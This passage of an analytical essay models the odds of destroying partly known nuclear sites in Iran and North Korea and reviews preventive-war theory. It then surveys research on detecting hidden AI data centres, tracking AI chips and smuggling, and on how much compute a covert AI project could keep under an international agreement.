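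In November 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security reported another site, with tunnels and a security perimeter, near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible work had begun in December 2025, and by 24 November 2026 there were at least four active tunnel entrances. The institute wrote that a "nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out". Sam Lair, who had earlier helped match Kim Jong Un's photographs to Kangson, told Cook that the entrances and location resembled Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to know.

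Lair's explanation is better supported at this stage. A position halfway between two nuclear sites is weak evidence of a nuclear purpose, since central Iran has much other military construction. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" would also apply to almost any new tunnel in Iran. Putting Behjatabad on the nuclear list now would repeat the reasoning that sent Americans into the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

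#### How far back was Iran set?

Within two weeks of the American attack, officials gave very different estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme. Trump said on 22 June 2025 that the enrichment sites were "obliterated". Two days later, news outlets reported a preliminary, low-confidence Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the attack had set the programme back by only months. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said on 25 June that several key facilities were destroyed and would take years to rebuild. Grossi said at the end of the month that Iran could have some cascades enriching uranium again within months. On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at up to two years.

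The officials disagreed partly because of politics and haste, but also because they were answering different questions. Ratcliffe said rebuilding Fordow could take years, while Grossi said Iran could assemble a few cascades elsewhere in months. An estimate of the time to a bomb depends mainly on whether Iran can reach its 60 per cent enriched uranium and has working centrifuges to enrich it further, and photographs of craters cannot show either.

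Later events partly support both camps. In November 2026, Reuters still described Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, and there is no public evidence that Iran has made a weapon. But a new conflict began in February 2026, with further attacks on Natanz. In late November, Cook reported that Trump was again threatening large-scale strikes. These attacks and threats suggest that the first campaign had not settled the matter.

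Because Iran has no nuclear weapon, the United States and Israel could miss a site in one campaign, watch for new construction and bomb again eight months later. Their errors led to delays, more spending and missile attacks on their cities and bases. North Korea could answer the first campaign with nuclear weapons, so an attacker would probably not be able to correct its target list and mount a second.

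Iran's losses are also easier to audit. The IAEA could quantify the missing uranium because inspectors had measured the stock before the war. Nobody outside North Korea has ever measured its highly enriched uranium. If an attacker bombed Yongbyon and Kangson, analysts would have no agreed starting figure for calculating how much was missing.

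## Calculations and theories of striking a partly known programme

Planners do not know how many nuclear sites North Korea has or what share they have found, but they can assume values for both and calculate how good a target list would have to be for a strike to succeed. The results are much worse for a disarming strike than for a delaying one.

### The chance of destroying every site

Suppose North Korea has N important sites. Intelligence agencies locate each one with probability d, and an attacker destroys a located site with probability k. The attack then destroys any given site with probability dk. If the outcome at one site has no bearing on the others, the attacker destroys all of them with probability (dk)^N and can expect N(1 − dk) to survive. For 30 sites, a number chosen only for illustration, the formulas give:

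| Chance of locating a site (d) | Chance of destroying a located site (k) | Chance of destroying all 30 | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2% | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 3% | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 55% | 0.6 |

If d and k are both 0.9, the attack destroys 24 of the 30 sites on average but has only about a 1 in 550 chance of destroying them all. If both are 0.99, that chance is about 55 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, both would have to be about 0.998.

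An attacker can raise k by using more weapons. If each bomb works nine times in ten and bombs fail independently, using two raises k from 0.9 to 0.99. More bombs do not raise d, and if d is 0.9, even perfect bombs give only a 4 per cent chance of destroying every site. In Iraq in 1991, d was below 0.4, because American planners had listed at most eight of the 21 nuclear facilities.

### Why analysts miss several sites at once

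The formula for complete success treats each site as independent, but analysts often miss several sites for the same reason. Iraq's plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat used the same unusual enrichment method, and planners had not recognised either as nuclear before the war. Analysts who expect North Korean centrifuges to be in tunnels could miss every plant housed in an ordinary-looking factory.

Shared errors can greatly change the chance of complete success without changing the average number of missed sites. Here are three ways in which analysts could locate 27 of 30 sites on average:

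- They find each site independently with probability 0.9. Their chance of finding all 30 is 4 per cent.
- They rely on a stolen copy of the government's own list, which has a 90 per cent chance of being genuine and is otherwise worthless. Their chance of finding all 30 is 90 per cent.
- They always recognise 27 sites of a familiar type and never recognise the other three. They have no chance of finding all 30.

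An official who hears only that the agencies find about 90 per cent of sites cannot tell whether a complete target list is likely or impossible.

N is also unknown. Planners can count the sites on their list, but they need to know d to work out how many are missing. With 27 sites on the list, the total is probably about 30 if d is 0.9 and about 45 if d is 0.6, so about 3 sites would be missing in the first case and 18 in the second.

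When biologists count fish, they get around this problem by comparing two independent samples. Suppose two teams of analysts each find 20 sites, and 16 are on both lists. The first team has found 80 per cent of the second team's sites. If it has found the same share of all the sites in the country, there are about 25, one more than the two teams have found between them. But the method works only if the teams search in unrelated ways. Two teams that use the same satellites and look for the same features will tend to find the same easy sites, and their agreement will make the list look more complete than it is.

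### What a delaying strike would leave

For a delaying strike, the share of production capacity that survives matters more than the number of sites. VERTIC estimated that by June 2026 the known plants at Yongbyon and Kangson had a combined capacity of about 91,000 separative work units a year and could make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea*. That is enough for 15 weapons at 25 kilograms each. At the rate Hecker assumed for Yongbyon in 2010, the same capacity would yield about 455 kilograms, so the total depends on how engineers run the cascades.

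If an attacker destroyed everything except one plant with a tenth of the total capacity, that plant could still make 37.5 kilograms a year, enough for one and a half weapons. North Korea would need nearly seven years to enrich the uranium for ten more weapons, instead of eight months. If it took three years to replace the lost plants, the attack would have prevented about 40 weapons' worth of production. VERTIC's total of 375 kilograms covers only plants that outsiders know about, so a secret plant of this size would add to that total and would keep producing after the known plants were destroyed.

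In this calculation, the effect of a missed site is proportional to its capacity. A missed plant with a quarter of the capacity would make uranium for nearly four weapons a year, still far below 15. In a disarming strike, by contrast, a single missed warhead could destroy a city.

The harm from missing a plant also depends on how many warheads the country already has. North Korea has about 60, so one and a half more each year would increase its arsenal by 2.5 per cent. The same plant in a country with no nuclear weapons could produce enough uranium for a first bomb in eight months. The calculation leaves out retaliation, so this difference favours a delaying strike on North Korea only if the attacker can avoid retaliation with the existing warheads.

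### Why a government might attack on suspicion

Formulas for destroying sites do not explain when a government would attack. Political scientists have studied this as a problem of preventive war, a war that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that much depends on whether the rival's military investments are visible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

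1. A state can shift the balance of power quickly by investing in weapons.
2. An adversary that sees the investment can threaten a preventive war before the weapons are ready.
3. If the adversary would see any investment, the threat deters it, and there is no war.
4. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete the weapons in secret and present them as an accomplished fact.
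5. The adversary knows about this temptation, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

The argument explains how two governments can fight a war that neither would have chosen with full information. Iraq in 2003 fits it fairly well, since the United States went to war over a nuclear programme that no longer existed. But the threat in the second step is credible only if an attack would work, which depends on the target list.

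In a simplified calculation, suppose a war would do the attacker 20 units of harm and a nuclear-armed rival would do it 100. An attack certain to stop the programme would be worthwhile if the chance that the programme existed was above 20 per cent. If the attack had a 50 per cent chance of success, that threshold would rise to 40 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of success, the attack would not be worthwhile even if the programme certainly existed. An attacker that recognises its target list is incomplete therefore has a reason for restraint.

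A suspected state could try to prevent an attack by opening its facilities. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model a country that can accept or refuse inspections. If it refuses, its enemy decides whether to strike. Only the country knows whether inspections would harm it greatly or fairly little. A refusal is hard to interpret because a country with nothing nuclear to hide may have other strong reasons to keep inspectors out, as Saddam Hussein did.

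#### When to attack

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models the decision to strike over time. One state can work on a bomb while another gets imperfect information about its progress. If the two cannot agree on a deal, the second state waits until a bomb seems imminent before it attacks. Luck determines when the programme makes progress and when the second state finds out. The second state may therefore be surprised by a finished weapon, or attack a programme that was further from one than it seemed.

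A government that waits may learn more about a programme or see it stall, but the programme may also spread to more sites. If d and k are both 0.9, the chance of destroying a programme is 81 per cent with one site, 53 per cent with three and 12 per cent with ten. A government that waits for proof that a programme is close to a bomb could therefore find it too spread out to destroy. Israel attacked Syria's reactor while there was still only one essential building to hit.

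Better intelligence or a greater ability to strike may discourage some would-be nuclear states and encourage others, according to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of work by Bas and Coe. For example, a government that trusts its intelligence might wait longer, giving a programme more time to grow.

These models are about states that do not yet have the bomb. In an online appendix, Bas and Coe show what happens in their model once state B has acquired it. State A offers to keep the share of the disputed good that it could expect to win in a war, plus a share equal to B's cost of fighting. If A could expect to win 40 per cent and fighting would cost B 10 per cent, A keeps half. B accepts the other half because it equals what B could expect from a war after its own costs, so there is no war.

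By this logic, the moment for a preventive war against North Korea had passed by about 2006. The United States did not attack in 2003, when it suspected that the North was separating plutonium at Yongbyon. The danger to Seoul was probably one reason. But the terms of the bargain in the model depend on how A would do in a war, so if better sensors made a disarming strike more likely to succeed, A could demand more from B without attacking.

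### Can sensors find the missiles?

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that nuclear forces are becoming much easier to find and destroy. Their argument is stronger on destroying forces than on finding them. They calculate that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives the later figure as about 90 per cent. At 80 per cent, two warheads would have a 96 per cent chance of destroying the silo if their failures were unrelated. These figures are for nuclear warheads and correspond to k in the formula. Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding targets, especially mobile ones, "remains the biggest obstacle".

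To test whether better sensors could overcome it, Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the network different sensors could see:

- Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. On a usable pass, one sees 90 per cent of the roads on average, and each satellite makes about two and a half such passes a day. If the United States and its allies shared all their military radar satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.
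- Four drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously. Mountains or distance would hide the rest.
- Four stealthy drones inside the country could identify vehicles on 84 per cent of the roads within five minutes of an alert from another sensor.
- The two groups of drones together could cover 97 per cent.

The combination works well because the sensors have different blind spots. The drones outside the country see the coasts well, and those inside can reach the central valleys. If the two groups had missed roads independently of each other, together they would have covered about 93 per cent.

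An attacker that could cover 97 per cent of the roads might still find fewer than 97 per cent of the launchers, because some may be in tunnels and those on roads may look like ordinary trucks. Even if an attacker had a 97 per cent chance of finding each launcher and destroyed every one it found, its chance of destroying all of them would be 74 per cent for ten launchers, 40 per cent for 30 and 0.2 per cent for 200. The drones inside the country would also have to be in place before the attack. If North Korea detected them, it might disperse or fire its missiles.

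A mobile launcher can also move between satellite passes. At an average of 20 kilometres an hour, it can travel eight kilometres in a 24-minute gap, so by the next pass it could be anywhere in an area of about 200 square kilometres. That area is too large to bomb, so an attacker would have to find the launcher again before striking.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald modelled whether radar satellites could keep track of moving launchers, which is harder than seeing a road every 24 minutes. MacDonald found that this would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the target country could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that other scholars underestimate the difficulty because they implicitly assume that launcher crews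 will operate badly.

The cost of satellites may be falling. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Commercial satellites have also become smaller and cheaper. They add that new technology can also protect nuclear forces, for example through new ways to deceive an enemy and more robust communications.

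Lieber and Press expect countermeasures to fall short, mainly because the side hunting for missiles is usually richer and because solving one problem tends to create another. For example, crews that avoid coastal roads crowd into a smaller area inland, and crews that stay off the radio are easier to cut off from their commanders. They also call concealment "fail deadly", because an enemy that learns how to find one launcher may be able to find them all, possibly without the owner realising. Like a shared error, such a discovery could affect many launchers at once, here to the attacker's benefit, and it could bring the odds closer to those of the stolen list than to those of 30 separate searches.

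MacDonald's objection is convincing for a system that relies on satellites alone, but it does not settle whether a mix of satellites, drones and ground sensors would work against a country as small as North Korea. Lieber and Press have shown that such a mix could make movement by road very dangerous, but not that it could find every nuclear missile. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), Jeffrey Lewis doubted that the United States could combine so much data reliably and get it to commanders in time, and he expected the North Koreans to develop countermeasures.

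Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought that Lieber and Press might have slightly exaggerated how vulnerable launchers are, but accepted the general trend. His other objection to their theory was that no past crisis between a great power and a small nuclear state ended in a disarming strike, even though it has always been doubtful that small arsenals would survive one and stronger enemies have considered attacking them. Conventional deterrence, allies, norms and geography all helped to prevent such strikes.

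### A model of concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether secret programmes will become easier to hide as technology improves. They worry that AI could replace some of the expert knowledge needed to design a bomb or run centrifuges, and that 3D printing could replace purchases that intelligence agencies now track. Better satellites and AI analysis of images and trade data would make secret programmes easier to detect.

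The model has two indices. One measures technology that helps secret programmes. It starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. The other measures detection technology, which starts at 50 and improves in jumps, because Allison and Herzog think governments usually upgrade it after a crisis. The gap is the first index minus the second, so it starts at −30. The probability that outsiders detect a secret programme is

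0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)).

Detection is nearly certain at the start, and its probability never falls below 10 per cent. The probability drops sharply around the point where the two indices cross, from 98 per cent when the detection index is ten points ahead to 12 per cent when it is ten points behind. The results therefore depend mostly on when the indices cross.

Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance a year of beginning a secret weapons programme, which gives a worldwide rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. In an "opportunistic" version, the rate can rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection. They also test a "moonshot" in which governments make three large improvements in detection within six years, instead of two smaller ones. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected programme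 within ten years.

| Growth of concealment technology | Normal detection | Moonshot | Opportunistic | Opportunistic, with moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months at first | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Doubles every 25 months at first | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months at first | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly, but hardly affects it when concealment improves very fast. In the fast case, the calculated crossing comes at about 13 months without the moonshot and 17 months with it, so the extra spending delays it by only four months. Allison and Herzog therefore conclude that fast progress would call for controls on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

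Much of this follows from the chosen ceilings. Concealment can reach 120, but detection reaches only 82 even with the moonshot, so concealment overtakes detection in every scenario that runs long enough. Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure the problem rather than a forecast, and most of the parameters are judgments. At least one of their statements about the parameters looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula it would reduce the expected number of undetected programmes by only about 6 per cent.

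The growth rates are based partly on how quickly general-purpose AI models have improved, but concealment may not improve nearly as fast. A better model might help an engineer design a cascade, but the engineer would still need uranium, rotors, electricity and a building. The ceiling of 120 is meant to represent such physical limits, though nobody knows where it should be.

The model also covers only whether outsiders detect a programme, not whether they locate its sites. A strike planner would need a separate, lower probability for finding each site.

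### What outsiders know after a strike

A strike mainly destroys sites the attacker knows about, so unknown sites make up a larger share of those that survive. In the 30-site example with d and k at 0.9, the attacker starts out knowing 90 per cent of the sites. Of the 5.7 that survive on average, three were unknown and 2.7 were known but withstood the attack, so the attacker knows less than half of what is left. If better bombs raise k to 0.99, only about 3.3 sites survive, but they are harder to find because the attacker knows just 8 per cent of them.

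The bombed government can see which sites the attacker hit and infer that many of the others are still secret, although the attacker may have known about some and spared them because they were too deep or too close to civilians. It can then move equipment and material to places that were not hit. If the attacker bombed a site that only a few people knew about, the government also has a clue to the source of the leak.

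Inspectors are likely to lose access after a strike, as they did in Iran, because a government that expects another attack will worry that their reports could help plan it. North Korea already keeps inspectors out, so outsiders have less to lose, but an attack would make the inspectors' return even less likely. It would also destroy the buildings that foreign analysts understand best. Analysts recognised the second plant at Yongbyon partly because it looked like Kangson, and if North Korea lost both, it would have good reason to choose a different design.

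Hiding sites is expensive because it can mean digging tunnels, duplicating equipment, working at night and forgoing foreign suppliers. A government will spend more on it once an attack has shown that known sites are unsafe. Inside Science's article notes that leaders who think their arsenal is vulnerable may build more weapons and spread them over more places. This would increase N and probably lower d, and either change would make a later disarming strike less likely to succeed. It would also make the country's military investments less visible, and that is when Debs and Monteiro expect governments to attack on inconclusive evidence.

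An attack could temporarily make parts of the programme easier to find. Crews may drive material out of damaged sites, officials may discuss the losses over channels that outsiders can intercept, and engineers have to order replacement parts. An attacker prepared to monitor this activity could locate sites it had missed. But the survivors would know they were being watched and would probably keep such movements and messages to a minimum.

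The loss of information also makes a second strike less effective. If the attacker struck the 5.7 surviving sites with d and k unchanged, about one would be left, compared with about three if the chance of locating each site had fallen to 0.5.

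## Studies of how well hidden AI computing sites can be found

Governments may one day search for secret AI projects as they now search for hidden centrifuges. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the training of powerful AI models, and some strategists want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Either approach would work poorly if a country could hide the computers, so researchers have begun studying how large a data centre can get before outsiders notice it. Almost all their evidence comes from data centres that nobody was trying to hide.

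Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips. AI compute consists of these chips and the buildings that power and cool them. Researchers measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A covert AI project develops AI on compute that a state or company hides.

### What gives a large data centre away

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a big power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large AI data centres, listed 96 of them in November 2026. The largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips.

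Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI computing site from a warehouse or factory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue. Analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove, then work out the site's power use and likely number of chips. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

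Records and people can also reveal large data centres. In the United States, owners normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give an address and a building plan. Suppliers keep records of the chips and cooling equipment they sell. Builders, technicians and researchers know about the site, and any of them might disclose it.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the figure at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

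The catalogue's growth is weak evidence that analysts could find a secret site, because a government would not announce the site's location, and the analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database. For example, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county, and recognised buildings like ones they had seen in Indiana.

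The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with satellite images and found inconsistencies. The study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear outward signs. It cites researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside.

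Images also do not show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that can help determine this. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The study concludes that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm, and that hiding it is expensive. The method works only at a site whose location is already known, because an inspector has to attach the meter.

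### How the signs fade with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the most direct study of how detection varies with a site's size. It comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to humanity, and examines what would distinguish each of three sizes of site from an ordinary building.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Appearance from outside |
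|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air-conditioning units |

They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are "still mostly detectable" if nobody hides them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

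A site with 10,000 chips stands out because it produces so much heat in a small space. It needs only about 2,000 square metres, so it gives off 5,000 watts per square metre, about thirty times the figure Wood and colleagues gave for a typical centrifuge plant. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. There are millions of these smaller buildings, so even 3 per cent is a long list, and analysts would have to look at the number and size of the towers or find a second sign.

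Electricity records could provide one, if the power company shares them. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have large, steady loads, so investigators would have to rule them out too. At 100 kilowatts, the site would be one of millions of mid-sized customers.

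The 200-kilowatt centrifuge plant that Habib modelled uses about as much power as a data centre with 200 H100-equivalents, which puts it among the hardest sites on this scale to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use fifty times as much power, so a large AI project is much easier to find than a small enrichment plant.

#### The evidence for the 10-megawatt line

The 10-megawatt threshold is based mainly on one program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

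Four sites are too few to show that small data centres can't be found. A program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start finding sites at any size in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

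They also do not report how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centres. In a search of a million buildings, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms, and checking the false alarm at Kumchang-ri took nine months.

Some larger sites may be harder to recognise than the classifier's results suggest. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Such a data centre is probably large enough that Koopmanschap and Barten would expect satellite surveillance to work. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

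#### Sites that someone is trying to hide

A government running a covert project would try to remove or disguise signs of it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly predicts that inspectors would struggle with well-hidden data centres that have strong security.

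These are judgments rather than test results, and Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the subjects they have not investigated enough. A hidden site of 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts, and many people would have to build, supply and run it. An informant might therefore reveal it even if satellites did not, much as photographs taken inside Syria's reactor revealed its purpose.

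### What chip-ownership data shows

If investigators knew how many AI chips exist and who had them, they could estimate how many might be in secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78 per cent) had an identified owner, while the catalogue of data centres covered only 15 per cent. Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners.

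Most of those 4.5 million chips are probably in ordinary use. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the unnamed owners include small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many more chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

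That bound is less certain than it sounds, because the ownership of the 15.7 million chips was estimated rather than traced chip by chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data explains that the researchers estimate total sales, then use company accounts and analysts' reports to divide them among buyers. If Nvidia says that its biggest customers provided half its data-centre revenue, for example, they assign about half the chips to those companies. The method gives a good picture of the industry, in which five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But it would not reveal that an owner had moved 20,000 chips to an unlisted building.

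Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns AI chips, but not where they are or how they are used, and its standard figures for China exclude smuggled chips. As with North Korea's centrifuge purchases, the data can show who bought the equipment, but not where it is installed.

### The case for tracking chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart argued that inspectors should follow chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They gave three reasons.

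1. Some dangerous sites may be too small to find. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant data centres, so 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each might do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide it.
2. Chips are closer to what an agreement would restrict. More than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI when they wrote, so inspecting every large data centre would mean visiting many irrelevant and sometimes secret ones.
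3. The supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend watching data-centre construction. Chip tracking would make that search much easier because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, only chips made before the agreement can be missing if every new chip goes to a monitored site.

Parts of the supply chain are even narrower than the third argument suggests. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. North Korea had centrifuge suppliers in several countries and could learn to make its own parts. Few countries could learn to make advanced chips today. But China already has its own chip designers and factories, so foreign governments could track its output only if it let inspectors in.

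In another respect, centrifuge parts were easier to track, because an order for thousands of tubes that fit a centrifuge was suspicious in itself. Companies legally buy AI chips by the hundred thousand, so investigators have to judge whether the buyer is genuine. BIS, the US export-control agency, publishes a list of warning signs to help sellers do this.

#### What smuggling reveals about chip tracking

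American restrictions on selling chips to China have provided a partial test of how well hidden AI computing can be found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

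Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it estimated how many chips dealers were selling inside China. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement gives the figure some support, but some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence.

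The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators have missed. Epoch AI thinks they have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 3 million at the lower rate and 375,000 at the higher one.

Trade records produce useful leads but seldom a destination:

- C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth $13.4 million, enough for perhaps a few hundred chips.
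- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI. Some of the difference may come from how the two countries classify goods.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

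Counting chips on site was useful in the Megaspeed case because purchase records alone would not have revealed that some were missing. But the count could not show where the missing chips had gone.

The smuggling record suggests that any international agreement would start with hundreds of thousands of chips in locations unknown to outsiders. It does not prove that chip tracking would fail under such an agreement, because the United States was trying to control exports through private sellers, without inspectors in Chinese data centres or a complete register of chips.

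#### Would scattered sites stay secret?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has published *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which argues that a large scattered network would probably be discovered. It describes an operation with tens of thousands of small nodes. Technicians would have to visit each node to set it up and maintain it, and any technician might report the operation. Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious places, and an initial round-up of chips would leave few for an evader to use.

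This is persuasive for tens of thousands of sites but less so for the 20 larger ones that Scher and Thiergart described. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of 20 would be exposed would be 18 per cent. With 10,000 sites, at least one would almost certainly be exposed. But discovering one site would prove only that the country was cheating. To find the others, investigators would need records, network connections or people linking the sites.

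### How much compute could a covert project keep?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. Its recommended course, called Plan A, would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both countries could inspect. The project estimated that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

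The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, says in his essay *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is slightly above the top of the project's range, though readers could easily take it as the expected loss.

Small percentages can still be large numbers of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 per cent would be 200,000 and 1.4 per cent would be 2.8 million. The low figure is twice the size of the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000.

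The smuggling estimates provide a rough check on the project's range. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025. That would be 0.33 per cent of the 2029 total, well inside the range. If China kept all of them working and hidden, it could reach that share without diverting any more. The top of the range could be too low if smuggling continued at a similar pace until the deal. But many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could find them after an agreement.

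The AI Futures Project calls its estimate a best guess, and its members disagreed about it while writing. The range also does not account for the chance that someone discovers the covert project after the deal begins.

#### The dispute over what hidden chips could achieve

Alexander reports the project's calculation that a covert effort with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give China a decisive advantage. The main reason is that about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be working on AI research in monitored data centres, some 200 times as many as the 500,000 in the covert project. Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of more efficient training methods, which a covert team could copy from published research.

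In discussion after the scenario's release, a critic argued that the plan did too little to stop such discoveries, and that researchers would probably publish a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that the plan includes significant measures against this, and a third thought about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. A fourth said secrecy would not solve the problem, because the American and Chinese governments would both know of an efficient method and could each use it covertly.

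The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on the assumption that progress in methods will be slow. A single discovery that cut compute needs by a factor of 100 would make 500,000 H100-equivalents as useful as 50 million were before. The monitored projects could use the discovery too, but only if the agreement allowed them to. If the agreement held them at a fixed level of capability, a covert project could overtake them.

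### Why smaller sites matter more over time

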